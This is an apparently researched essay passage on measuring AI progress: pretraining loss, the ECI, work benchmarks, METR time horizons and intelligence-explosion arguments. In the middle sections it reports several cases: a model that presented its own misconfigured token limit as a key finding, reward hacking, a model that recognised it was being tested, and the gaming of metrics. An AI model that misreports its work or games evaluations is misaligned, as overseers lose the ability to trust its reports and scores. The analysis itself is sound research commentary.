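Anthropic's figures also fit this explanation. The loss of its released models fell from 0.313 for Claude 1, in March 2023, to 0.250 for Mythos Preview, in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. By November an unreleased model had reached 0.225, a fall of about 0.043 a year since April. That is twice the earlier rate but far short of a sevenfold acceleration. Techkoll reports that METR also sees a less distinct acceleration at Anthropic and attributes part of the difference to OpenAI's flat start. If something new were speeding up pretraining across the industry, both companies' curves would probably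 show a clearer break.

The two explanations imply different trends. If gw's is right, OpenAI's loss should soon fall more slowly, because a backlog of research and unused compute can be used up only once. The loss of OpenAI's unreleased model is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, which shows no slowdown yet, but one model is weak evidence.

### What loss leaves out

Kaplan's main objection is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. The table compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, as 机器之心 reports them, which can differ from Epoch AI's scores. For example, Fable 5.2 scores 179 on Anthropic's version and 174 on Epoch AI's.

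| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Score on Anthropic's ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points, or about a year and a half of progress at the rate Epoch AI measured for reasoning models. A limit on loss between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also all had the same loss, 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.5.

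Part of the gap comes from the compute used to answer questions. When a tester measures a model's loss, the model has to give its probabilities for the next token immediately. On a benchmark, o3 can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. Reinforcement learning taught it to use those tokens well, but it also had more compute for each answer than GPT-4o typically used. Loss therefore measures output at only one level of answering compute, close to the lowest possible.

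Ivanov estimated the share of progress that is not reflected in loss. The data covered 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI from its release date and the perplexity of its base model, adjusting for differences in tokens. The formula explained 90% of the variation. At a fixed perplexity, the ECI rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models. The estimated share is the ratio of these two rates, 52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

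If the same were true of the leading closed models, holding perplexity constant would cut the pace of progress by about half. Ivanov is unsure of this. Companies that could not lower their perplexity would put more effort into everything else, and the historical trend does not show how much they would gain. The release date is also a proxy for every improvement that perplexity does not reflect, including training on the outputs of better models, so the 52% is another residual. Still, the estimate shows that loss is a useful but incomplete measure, because the ECI rises at a fixed perplexity, but more slowly than when perplexity falls.

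### Loss as a limit

A developer facing a limit on loss would have reason to make its model's loss look worse than it is. Ivanov gives the example, as do Larsen and colleagues, of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z. A subtler version could assign such tokens a probability of one in a billion. Each would then have a loss of about 20.7, and if they made up one token in a thousand, the average loss would rise by about 0.02, which is nearly a year of OpenAI's progress before 2026.

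According to 机器之心, Kaplan gives less obvious examples. A developer might change how quickly learning slows at the end of pretraining, train the model partly on a different objective, or leave the test text in an unfamiliar format. None of these would necessarily weaken the finished product. Kaplan therefore argues that loss is easier to manipulate than the ECI, because customers don't pay for low loss. A company that wanted a lower ECI would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

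Larsen and colleagues reply that auditors could read the training code and data, and could briefly train the model to recover any hidden abilities. They concede that some cases would be unclear. For example, a company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, even though this changes its loss. The objection is weaker when loss is used to describe past models, since the developers of the models on OpenAI's chart had no limit to evade.

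Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller base models, which could be more dangerous. One badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated audit of four recent models, misaligned behaviour fell as the base models became stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise it was being tested, which could have improved its behaviour.

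A limit on loss also does not limit algorithmic efficiency. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would keep finding better methods without fully using them. If someone later lifted or broke the limit, capabilities could rise very quickly. They still support the proposal because the delay would be valuable and companies could add other limits later.

### Why loss and the ECI diverge

The ECI accelerated earlier than the loss did. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to past results and tested how well each predicted later ones. Two lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fitted best on three measures: the ECI, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the length of software tasks that models can complete. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost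 as well, and the three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best because a computer can check the answers.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), traces the ECI's acceleration in 2024 to OpenAI, whose models were ahead at the time. Anthropic's models had no such break until late 2025, when their rate also roughly doubled. On this reading each company sped up once, probably when it adopted reinforcement learning for reasoning on a large scale, and the industry did not speed up twice.

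OpenAI's loss was almost flat in 2024, while its ECI scores were rising faster than before. In 2026 its loss began to fall much faster, but METR found no matching break in the ECI or in its own index of capabilities.

One possible explanation is that neither scale has even units. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the ECI to IQ, where modelling assumptions set the size of a point, and compares loss to reaction time, which does not change in proportion to intelligence. It also suggests that the 2024 acceleration may be an artefact, because people choose benchmarks in response to what models can do.

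Uneven units could turn a straight line into a curve, but they can't easily remove a sudden break. If the ECI depended only on loss, through any smooth relationship, its slope would have changed at the break by the same factor as the slope of the loss. The ECI had been rising by 14 points a year, so it would have started to rise by about 100, or by 56 if the slope of the loss had only quadrupled. With so few models, the loss might have changed more gradually than METR's two lines suggest, which would weaken this argument. But it is hard to see how a change that large could fail to show up in the ECI unless something else affects the ECI too.

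A METR research note of 5 December 2026, which Techkoll describes, suggests that models also differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens, and that progress in this can raise benchmark scores even when loss barely changes. The ECI and METR's index both let models use tokens flexibly, so they reflect this ability as well as prediction, while loss reflects only prediction. The balance between the two abilities has varied among OpenAI's models. The note offers this explanation as a hypothesis and has had less review than METR's full reports.

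The hypothesis easily explains 2024, when o1 and o3 improved through longer reasoning with nearly the same loss as GPT-4o. It fits the ECI's steady pace in 2026 only if gains from using more tokens slowed down as gains from prediction sped up. That might have happened if OpenAI moved people and compute from reinforcement learning back to pretraining, but the published figures do not show whether it did.

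Testers could check this hypothesis by giving old and new models the same fixed number of output tokens. If it is correct, scores under a tight limit should show a sharper break in 2026 than the ECI does. When Epoch AI studied the earlier acceleration, it found no speed-up on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. But it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, and the limit applied to the number of attempts, not to the tokens a model could use on each one.

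## Paid work and human working time as measures of output

Units of loss and points on the ECI mean little outside AI research. Dollars and hours are more familiar, so some researchers measure how much paid work an AI system can do, or how long a person would need for the same tasks.

### Economic definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition does not depend on a theory of intelligence, because a system qualifies through its performance at work that people already pay for. The words "highly autonomous" exclude systems that need a person to guide each step.

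"Most" is harder to define. Suppose AI does better than people at 60 of the 100 kinds of job in an economy, but those 60 account for only 30% of wages. AI then outperforms people at most kinds of job but not at most work measured by wages, and the share measured by hours could differ from both. The definition also does not specify whether physical work counts.

The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test, under which AGI would be achieved when OpenAI's systems could earn about $100 billion in profit. This test is precise, but profit depends on much besides ability. A fund that earns 5% on $10 billion makes $500 million a year, while one that earns 20% on $10 million makes only $2 million, though the smaller fund's manager may well be the better investor. Profit also depends on reputation, since a hospital may pay more for a diagnosis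 from a company it trusts. And if the law requires a doctor to make every diagnosis, an excellent diagnostic program may earn nothing. Hanson doubted that optimisation power could be distinguished from wealth and power, and that doubt applies even more strongly to revenue.

### Tests of real work

Testing AI systems on the work itself removes most of these influences. OpenAI's GDPval, launched in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts in the occupation compare an AI's version with a professional's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 led at launch with 47.6%, and in March 2026 OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4.

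That looks close to outperforming humans, but GDPval supplies the instructions and files at the start, whereas much of a real job is finding out what the client needs. The score also counts every lost comparison equally, whether the AI lost because of an ugly font or a wrong drug dose.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that choosing fields by their share of the economy is a mistake because AI's impact is so uneven. Their GDPx benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite doing badly at software engineering. This selection of fields helps a buyer decide whether an expensive model is worth the money, but it omits too much paid work to show whether AI outperforms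 people at most of it.

A stricter test is whether an employer would accept the result. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the results by the standards they apply to employees, with 100% meaning that AI could take over the task. In October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November Hong reported that none of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard.

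A score of 65% does not mean that AI can do 65% of the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every one of those tasks if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Such a report could be worse than none, because a reader who missed the error would believe the finding.

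The task list also changes as models improve. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Such changes make growth hard to measure, as do the successive versions of ARC-AGI. If testers keep replacing mastered tasks with harder ones, scores could stay at 65% for years while AI takes over most of the original work.

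The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety launched in October 2025, tests AI on whole freelance projects. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the professional's. A reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article quotes early results for 240 projects in 23 fields. The best agent completed six projects (2.5%), and GPT-5 completed four (1.7%). Of the failures, 45.6% involved work below a professional standard and 35.7% involved incomplete or unusable files. These results are old by AI standards and do not show what the models of late 2026 can do.

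GPT-5 scored 57% across the ten mental abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues assess. Scores on whole projects can be much lower because one bad step can ruin the result. If a project has 20 independent steps and a system gets each right 83% of the time, it completes 2.4% of projects. At 97% per step, it completes 54%. A test of whole projects can therefore show almost no progress for a long time and then a sudden rise, even if the underlying skills improve steadily.

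### When AI makes work cheap

Yudkowsky objects that market prices leave the valuing to other people. Another problem is that the price of a task falls once AI can do it cheaply, so the measured value of AI's output can shrink as its ability grows.

Suppose people in a small economy pay for two things: a million pages of translation at $100 each and $100 million of nursing. An AI then learns to translate as well as people do, and competition cuts the price to $1 a page. Customers order five million pages, and nursing stays the same.

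| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pages translated | 1 million | 5 million |
| Spending on translation | $100 million | $5 million |
| Spending on nursing | $100 million | $100 million |
| Translation's share of spending | 50% | 5% |

Spending on translation has fallen by 95%, although people buy five times as many translated pages. Valuing all five million pages at the old price of $100 gives an overestimate of $500 million, because customers could have bought the extra four million pages at that price and chose not to. Each of those extra pages was worth less than $100 to them, but at least the $1 they paid.

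Economists handle this by holding prices fixed while they compare quantities. At the old prices, total output has tripled, from $200 million to $600 million. At the new prices, it has risen only 4%, from $101 million to $105 million. The Fisher index, which US statisticians use to measure economic growth, takes the geometric mean of the two ratios and gives a rise of 77%. The index is a sensible compromise for measuring an economy, but as a measure of the AI's ability, it still depends on how many pages customers wanted.

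OpenAI's definition has the same difficulty. An AI that was better than people at translation would outperform them at half of this economy's paid work before the change, but at only a twentieth afterwards. If "economically valuable" refers to current spending, each success gives more weight to the work that AI cannot yet do. AI might then take over nearly every job that existed in 2018 without ever outperforming people at most of the work that is still highly paid.

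Fixing the list of tasks and their prices at a certain date solves this problem. The Remote Labor Index can do this because it records what each project originally cost. Adding up the original prices of the projects that an AI completes gives a total that cannot fall merely because AI makes the work cheaper. However, an old list leaves out new kinds of work, including work that exists only because AI made it affordable.

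### How METR calculates a time horizon

Human working time is a way to measure a task's size without using its price. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. It does not measure how long the model takes or how long it can run on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete.

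METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. For some tasks without reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates. Each model then attempts every task six times, with a harness that gives it tools. METR's staff check for runs in which the model cheated, and fit a logistic curve to the results. One way to write it is:

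chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half for any value of β.

Suppose a model attempts nine tasks at each of four lengths, once each.

| Human time | Tasks solved | Chance on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
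| 15 minutes | 8 of 9 | 89% |
| 1 hour | 6 of 9 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 3 of 9 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 1 of 9 | 11% |

A curve with h = 2 hours and β = 1 fits these results exactly. The model therefore has a time horizon of 2 hours, even though none of the tasks takes 2 hours. The same curve reaches 80% at 30 minutes, so the model's 80% time horizon is 30 minutes.

A task's length explains only part of how hard it is for a model, so a model with a 2-hour horizon does not have a 50% chance of success on every 2-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

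### The trend and its uncertainty

METR first estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. With the larger set of tasks it adopted in January 2026, it found that they had doubled every three to four months since 2024. Horizons grow about threefold a year at the slower rate and eight- to sixteenfold at the faster one.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revises a January forecast that soon looked too low. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest time horizon, about 5 hours, and Cotra's median guess for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra, who had joined METR, raised the guess to over 100 hours for similar software tasks.

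The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 19 tasks were longer than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and 4 reliably. METR (2026) had acknowledged in January that even the larger set had few tasks beyond the latest models. Since May it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

In the invented example, solving two of the 16-hour tasks instead of one would have raised the model's horizon from 2 hours to about 2.4. A stronger model that solves every 15-minute and 1-hour task, eight of the 4-hour tasks and six of the 16-hour tasks would have a horizon of about 25 hours, and one more success on a 16-hour task would raise it to about 45. The stronger model's curve has to extend past the longest task to reach its horizon, so a small change in the slope changes the estimate by many hours.

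Choices in the analysis matter more for the same reason. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. The doubling time changed by no more than 10% in any of the recalculations.

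The trend is more reliable than the horizons because an error that changes all task times by the same factor does not affect it. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would affect the trend. For example, METR may have recruited stronger professionals for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks seem shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

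METR's trend may also depend on which tasks it uses. *How to game the METR plot* points out that one important range of task lengths contained only 14 tasks, mostly in cybersecurity and machine learning, which AI companies deliberately train for. A company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar tasks, without intending to influence METR's results. The trend would then be accurate for those skills but would overstate the rate of progress in others. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

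### Human hours and machine difficulty

Human time measures how hard a task is for people. Working out 100 digits of π takes many hours by hand but a tiny fraction of a second on a computer. METR avoids the most obvious problems of this kind by excluding long tasks that can be split into separate short ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems, for example, count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

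Even within METR's task set, difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with the time humans need. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the shape of this relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A run of quick doublings in time horizon may reflect the small rise in difficulty across that range as much as faster progress in the models.

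The hours also depend on how well the worker knows the project. METR's professionals know little about a project when they start, much like new employees. Someone who already knows the code might finish a 2-hour task far sooner, so a model with an 8-hour horizon may not be able to do what an experienced employee does in a day.

Human working time is harder to interpret for very long tasks. Debugging one failing test may take an hour that nobody can usefully divide, but Cotra argues that most projects lasting months consist of shorter pieces, which teams already share out. If projects could be divided perfectly, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size, and a longer horizon would add little. Cotra doubts that they could be, because people work better when they understand the whole project, and dividing up a six-month project might take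 two months. A METR colleague has suggested using the calendar time that a large team would need, so that a task wouldn't look harder merely because one person did it alone.

### Work that is hard to check

METR's update of 20 November 2026 added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

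Models' judgement is improving too, but it is not measured on a scale that allows a doubling time to be calculated. METR rated designs from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. The tasks need expert graders, who are slow and may disagree, so a tester cannot run them thousands of times.

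Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic theory on this difference. They divide work by whether people can measure the result, instead of by how much skill it takes. Proving a difficult theorem is measurable if a computer can check the proof, whereas choosing which theorem deserves a year's work mostly isn't. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls with more compute and knowledge, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time. The two costs produce four zones:

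| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

They predict that pay for measurable tasks, even prestigious ones, will fall towards the cost of the compute needed to do them. They expect pay to hold up for work that is hard to measure and for people who accept liability for what machines produce. Companies may also deploy agents whose work nobody has checked, because doing so is profitable.

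The theory helps to explain why models do better on benchmarks than at Epoch AI's work. Most benchmarks need results that a grader can score, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. The abilities that are easiest to test are therefore often the easiest to improve, and a high score is weak evidence of good judgement. If pay falls as the theory predicts, benchmarks will also increasingly cover the lowest-paid work. Catalini and colleagues allow for the boundary to move, since AI can also turn unmeasured work into measured work. Their wage forecasts are still only a model's predictions, and the dates depend on how quickly checking gets cheaper.

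The same score can also mean very different savings in human time, depending on how long the AI's work takes to check. Suppose a job takes a person 10 hours, and an AI does it almost for free but gets it right only half the time. Someone checks every result and redoes the failures from scratch. If a check takes 6 minutes, the average job takes 5.1 hours of human time. If a check takes 3 hours, the average is 8 hours, and if it takes 5 hours, the AI saves no time.

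## What an intelligence explosion means under each definition

Whether AI causes an intelligence explosion depends on how well it does one kind of work, the design of better AI. Good's argument that it will has four premises:

1. People can build a machine that surpasses them in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine is a better designer than any person.
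3. A better designer produces a better machine, which is in turn a better designer.
4. The gains continue for many rounds, without shrinking too much or taking too long.

Human intelligence would then fall far behind. Good thought this would "unquestionably" happen, but surpassing people at design guarantees only one round of improvement. People designed the first machine, so a better designer could presumably improve on it. The second machine would be designed by the first, which is already better at design than people, so improving on the second may be much harder.

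### Four readings of "intelligence"

If intelligence is optimisation power, machine design clearly requires it, because good designs are rare among all possible designs. It is harder to argue that this power would keep growing, since every extra 10 bits means reaching a set of outcomes about a thousand times smaller. A machine could also gain optimisation power by acquiring money or computers, without thinking any better. It is therefore easier to argue for an explosion of power than for an explosion of intelligence, and an explosion of power would matter just as much to anyone affected by it.

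Defining intelligence as success across many environments comes closest to Good's machine, which surpasses people at everything. But Legg and Hutter's measure gives designing AI a tiny weight because the task is complex, so a machine could raise its score without getting better at it. The score also has a maximum, so its growth must eventually level off, even though an agent near the maximum might still be inventing things faster and faster.

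Defining intelligence as learning efficiency supports the premise that more intelligent machines are better at designing machines, particularly where experiments are slow and expensive. But it makes endless growth in intelligence harder to defend, because even a perfect learner needs enough evidence to rule out wrong answers, just as a perfect player of an ARC-AGI-3 game still has to make some moves. An explosion might not need efficient learners, because copies of a slow learner can share what it has learned.

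If intelligence is defined as productivity, the feedback can be measured as the extra AI research done when AI systems join the researchers. But this definition makes it harder to conclude, as Good did, that human intelligence would be left far behind. A laboratory running a million copies of an average researcher would produce far more research, even though no copy would be more intelligent than a person.

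### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that the key quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much a mind gains by using its abilities to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms for itself or its successors. He warns that his own definition of intelligence may not suit this question, because there are few direct historical observations of how rare an outcome was.

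He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The crucial number was k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. A reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. For AI, a k below 1 would mean a "fizzle", a k slightly above 1 would mean steady growth like that of the world economy, and a k far above 1 would mean an explosion.

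The speed of growth also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, because it needed the small share of neutrons that appear after a delay. With the same k and no need for delayed neutrons, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky expects an AI to prefer quick investments, such as rewriting its own code, to slow ones, such as building chip factories. A gain of 0.1% an hour would compound to about 6,300-fold in a year if it continued.

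Human evolution is his main evidence that returns are high. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as one might expect if returns diminished steeply. The human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so the gain did not require a hundredfold increase in hardware.

The brain also uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra intelligence had been of little use, more efficient brain algorithms would have allowed the brain to shrink and save energy. It grew instead, which suggests that better algorithms made a larger brain more worthwhile. This is good evidence against very steep diminishing returns, but it can't establish the size of the returns, because nobody has a scale to show whether the two evolutionary steps were equally large.

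Chess programs provide evidence for both sides. Running the same program with exponentially more computing power raises its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, only linearly. Better algorithms helped much more. Deep Blue was rated about 2,700, and a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power.

In Yudkowsky's hardware example, computers double in speed every 18 months while human engineers think at a constant speed. If the engineers were programs running on those computers, the next doubling would take 18 months, the one after that 9 and the third 4.5, so speed would become infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky does not believe these figures, but he expects faster engineers to break the old trend. The economist Robert Lucas made a similar point about policy, arguing that a past pattern may not hold once the behaviour that produced it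 changes. This is a good reason not to extrapolate the old trend, but the new trend would also depend on how long it takes to build and test chips.

### Hanson's case against a local explosion

Hanson also expects very fast growth, and has predicted that the world economy could double every one to twelve months once computers can run copies of human minds. But he rejects a local explosion, in which one small project overtakes the rest of the world within days or months. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a passage in which Hanson compares this scenario to a comic-book plot and lists fifteen reasons to doubt it.

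Some of the reasons are about how minds work. Hanson thinks a brain resembles a city or an economy, in that its overall design matters less than a mass of useful detail. He also thinks each mental task uses many distinct modules, which would explain why people who do well at one task tend to do well at others. Other reasons are about innovation. Hanson argues that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses and most economic progress does not come from basic research. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he describes innovation as mostly little things, with occasional bigger ones.

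In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools improve one another until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of success. Yudkowsky answered that it would have to be doing something on a par with the invention of animal brains (Hanson and Yudkowsky).

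These positions follow from different views of whether intelligence is one thing. Yudkowsky thinks that many abilities come from the same basic algorithms in a mind, so improving those algorithms would help with everything, including the search for the next improvement. He also argues that no number of chimpanzees could match one human's intellectual output, so better minds matter more than additional ones. Hanson thinks intelligence is a large collection of skills and tools, so no single improvement would raise all of it. A project would need many separate innovations to pull ahead, and the rest of the world would be producing most of them.

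Language models provide some support for each view. A single training process can improve a model at mathematics, translation and programming together, which fits Yudkowsky's view better. But no company has pulled far ahead, which fits the opposing view better. In autumn 2026 the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within eight ECI points of one another, or about seven months of progress at the recent rate. Correlations between benchmark scores do not settle the question, since separate modules that each help with many tasks would also produce them.

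### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a formula for the speed of an explosion in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Here optimisation power means the design effort applied to the system, weighted by quality, not the rarity of an outcome. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If I is the system's intelligence, three simple cases are:

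- Constant effort and constant recalcitrance give linear growth.
- Effort proportional to I and constant recalcitrance give exponential growth.
- Effort proportional to I and recalcitrance proportional to 1/I give hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time.

Bostrom's model of an explosion uses the third case. According to Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, intelligence in this model grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Bostrom supports the assumption of falling recalcitrance with Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) and advances in software. If roughly constant effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, each added unit takes less effort than the last. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, because economists found that each doubling took about 18 times as much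 research in 2014 as in 1971.

Whether recalcitrance rose or fell depends on the unit. The effort needed to double the number of transistors rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. But if that number doubled every two years, the 2014 doubling added about three million times as many transistors as the 1971 one, so the effort per added transistor fell more than 100,000-fold. Bostrom's formula doesn't specify a unit of intelligence, so it gives no basis for choosing between these figures. It also doesn't specify how much design effort a given amount of intelligence can supply.

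### The problem of scale

Suppose an AI system's score rises by 10 points a year. The table shows the score and two ways of transforming it.

| Year | Score, s | 2^(s/10) | 1/(50 − s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 30 | 8 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 40 | 16 | 0.100 |

The score grows linearly, and 2^(s/10) doubles every year. The last column grows by 33%, then 50%, then 100%, and would reach infinity in year 5. All three columns rank the years in the same order. If only that order is meaningful, the measure is ordinal and any of the columns would represent it equally well, so it cannot show an explosion or rule one out.

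An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) gives the example of temperature in degrees Celsius. Such a scale can show that each year's gain is larger than the last, but not that intelligence has doubled. Measuring a doubling requires a ratio scale, such as length, which has a true zero. The philosopher David Chalmers's "proportionality thesis" also requires a ratio scale. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

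*There is no IQ for AI* argues that graphs of AI progress often have an axis that doesn't measure anything specific. Several measures in use have clear units, but they usually measure something other than intelligence.

| Measure | What its units mean | Problem as a scale of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Share of questions answered correctly | Some points may take far more ability than others |
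| Elo rating | Equal gaps mean equal odds of winning | Covers only one game and has no true zero |
| ECI | Equal gaps mean equal changes in log-odds on a given benchmark | Relies on an assumed formula and has no true zero |
| Pretraining loss | Average prediction error, with a true zero | Ability need not change in proportion |
| Time horizon | Human working time, with a true zero | Difficulty need not rise in proportion to time |
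| Optimisation power | Bits, with a true zero | Depends on the baseline and the goal |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Compute needed for a fixed result | Describes a method, not a model's ability |

Benchmark scores are the weakest basis for claims about growth, because a one-point gain doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. If one model solves half of them and another solves a third, the first is probably better, but the scores don't show by how much. Ho and colleagues give the ECI equal steps by assuming that scores rise roughly in proportion to capability until a benchmark is too easy. The assumption is reasonable, but a different one could stretch or compress the scale.

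Even a ratio scale may not settle the question. Going from 40 to 80 bits only doubles optimisation power, but random search would need about a trillion times as many tries to get there. Time horizons pose the same problem. Lewis points out that if ability were proportional to the horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, which more than doubled the horizon, would be a greater advance than all the progress before it. That is hard to believe, and on a logarithmic scale the step is only about one and a quarter doublings.

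A claim of an explosion is safer if it is about something with an agreed unit. For example, the claim could be that the compute needed to reach a fixed loss will halve in a year, then halve again in six months, and again in three. Researchers could test this by measurement without having to decide how much intelligence a halving represents.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level. He argues against the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. That would require growth to keep accelerating for a long time. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years.

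He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth often slows down. In 1960, a model based on accelerating population growth predicted that the human population would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find once people have found the easy ones. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Replacing human researchers with AI does not make the remaining ideas easier to find, but it could supply much more research effort, so the outcome depends on whether effort grows faster than difficulty.

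A third objection is that bottlenecks limit acceleration. If the steps that take up nine-tenths of a process's time become almost instantaneous and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. This is a strong objection to unlimited acceleration, but a tenfold speedup would still fit a decade of research into a year.

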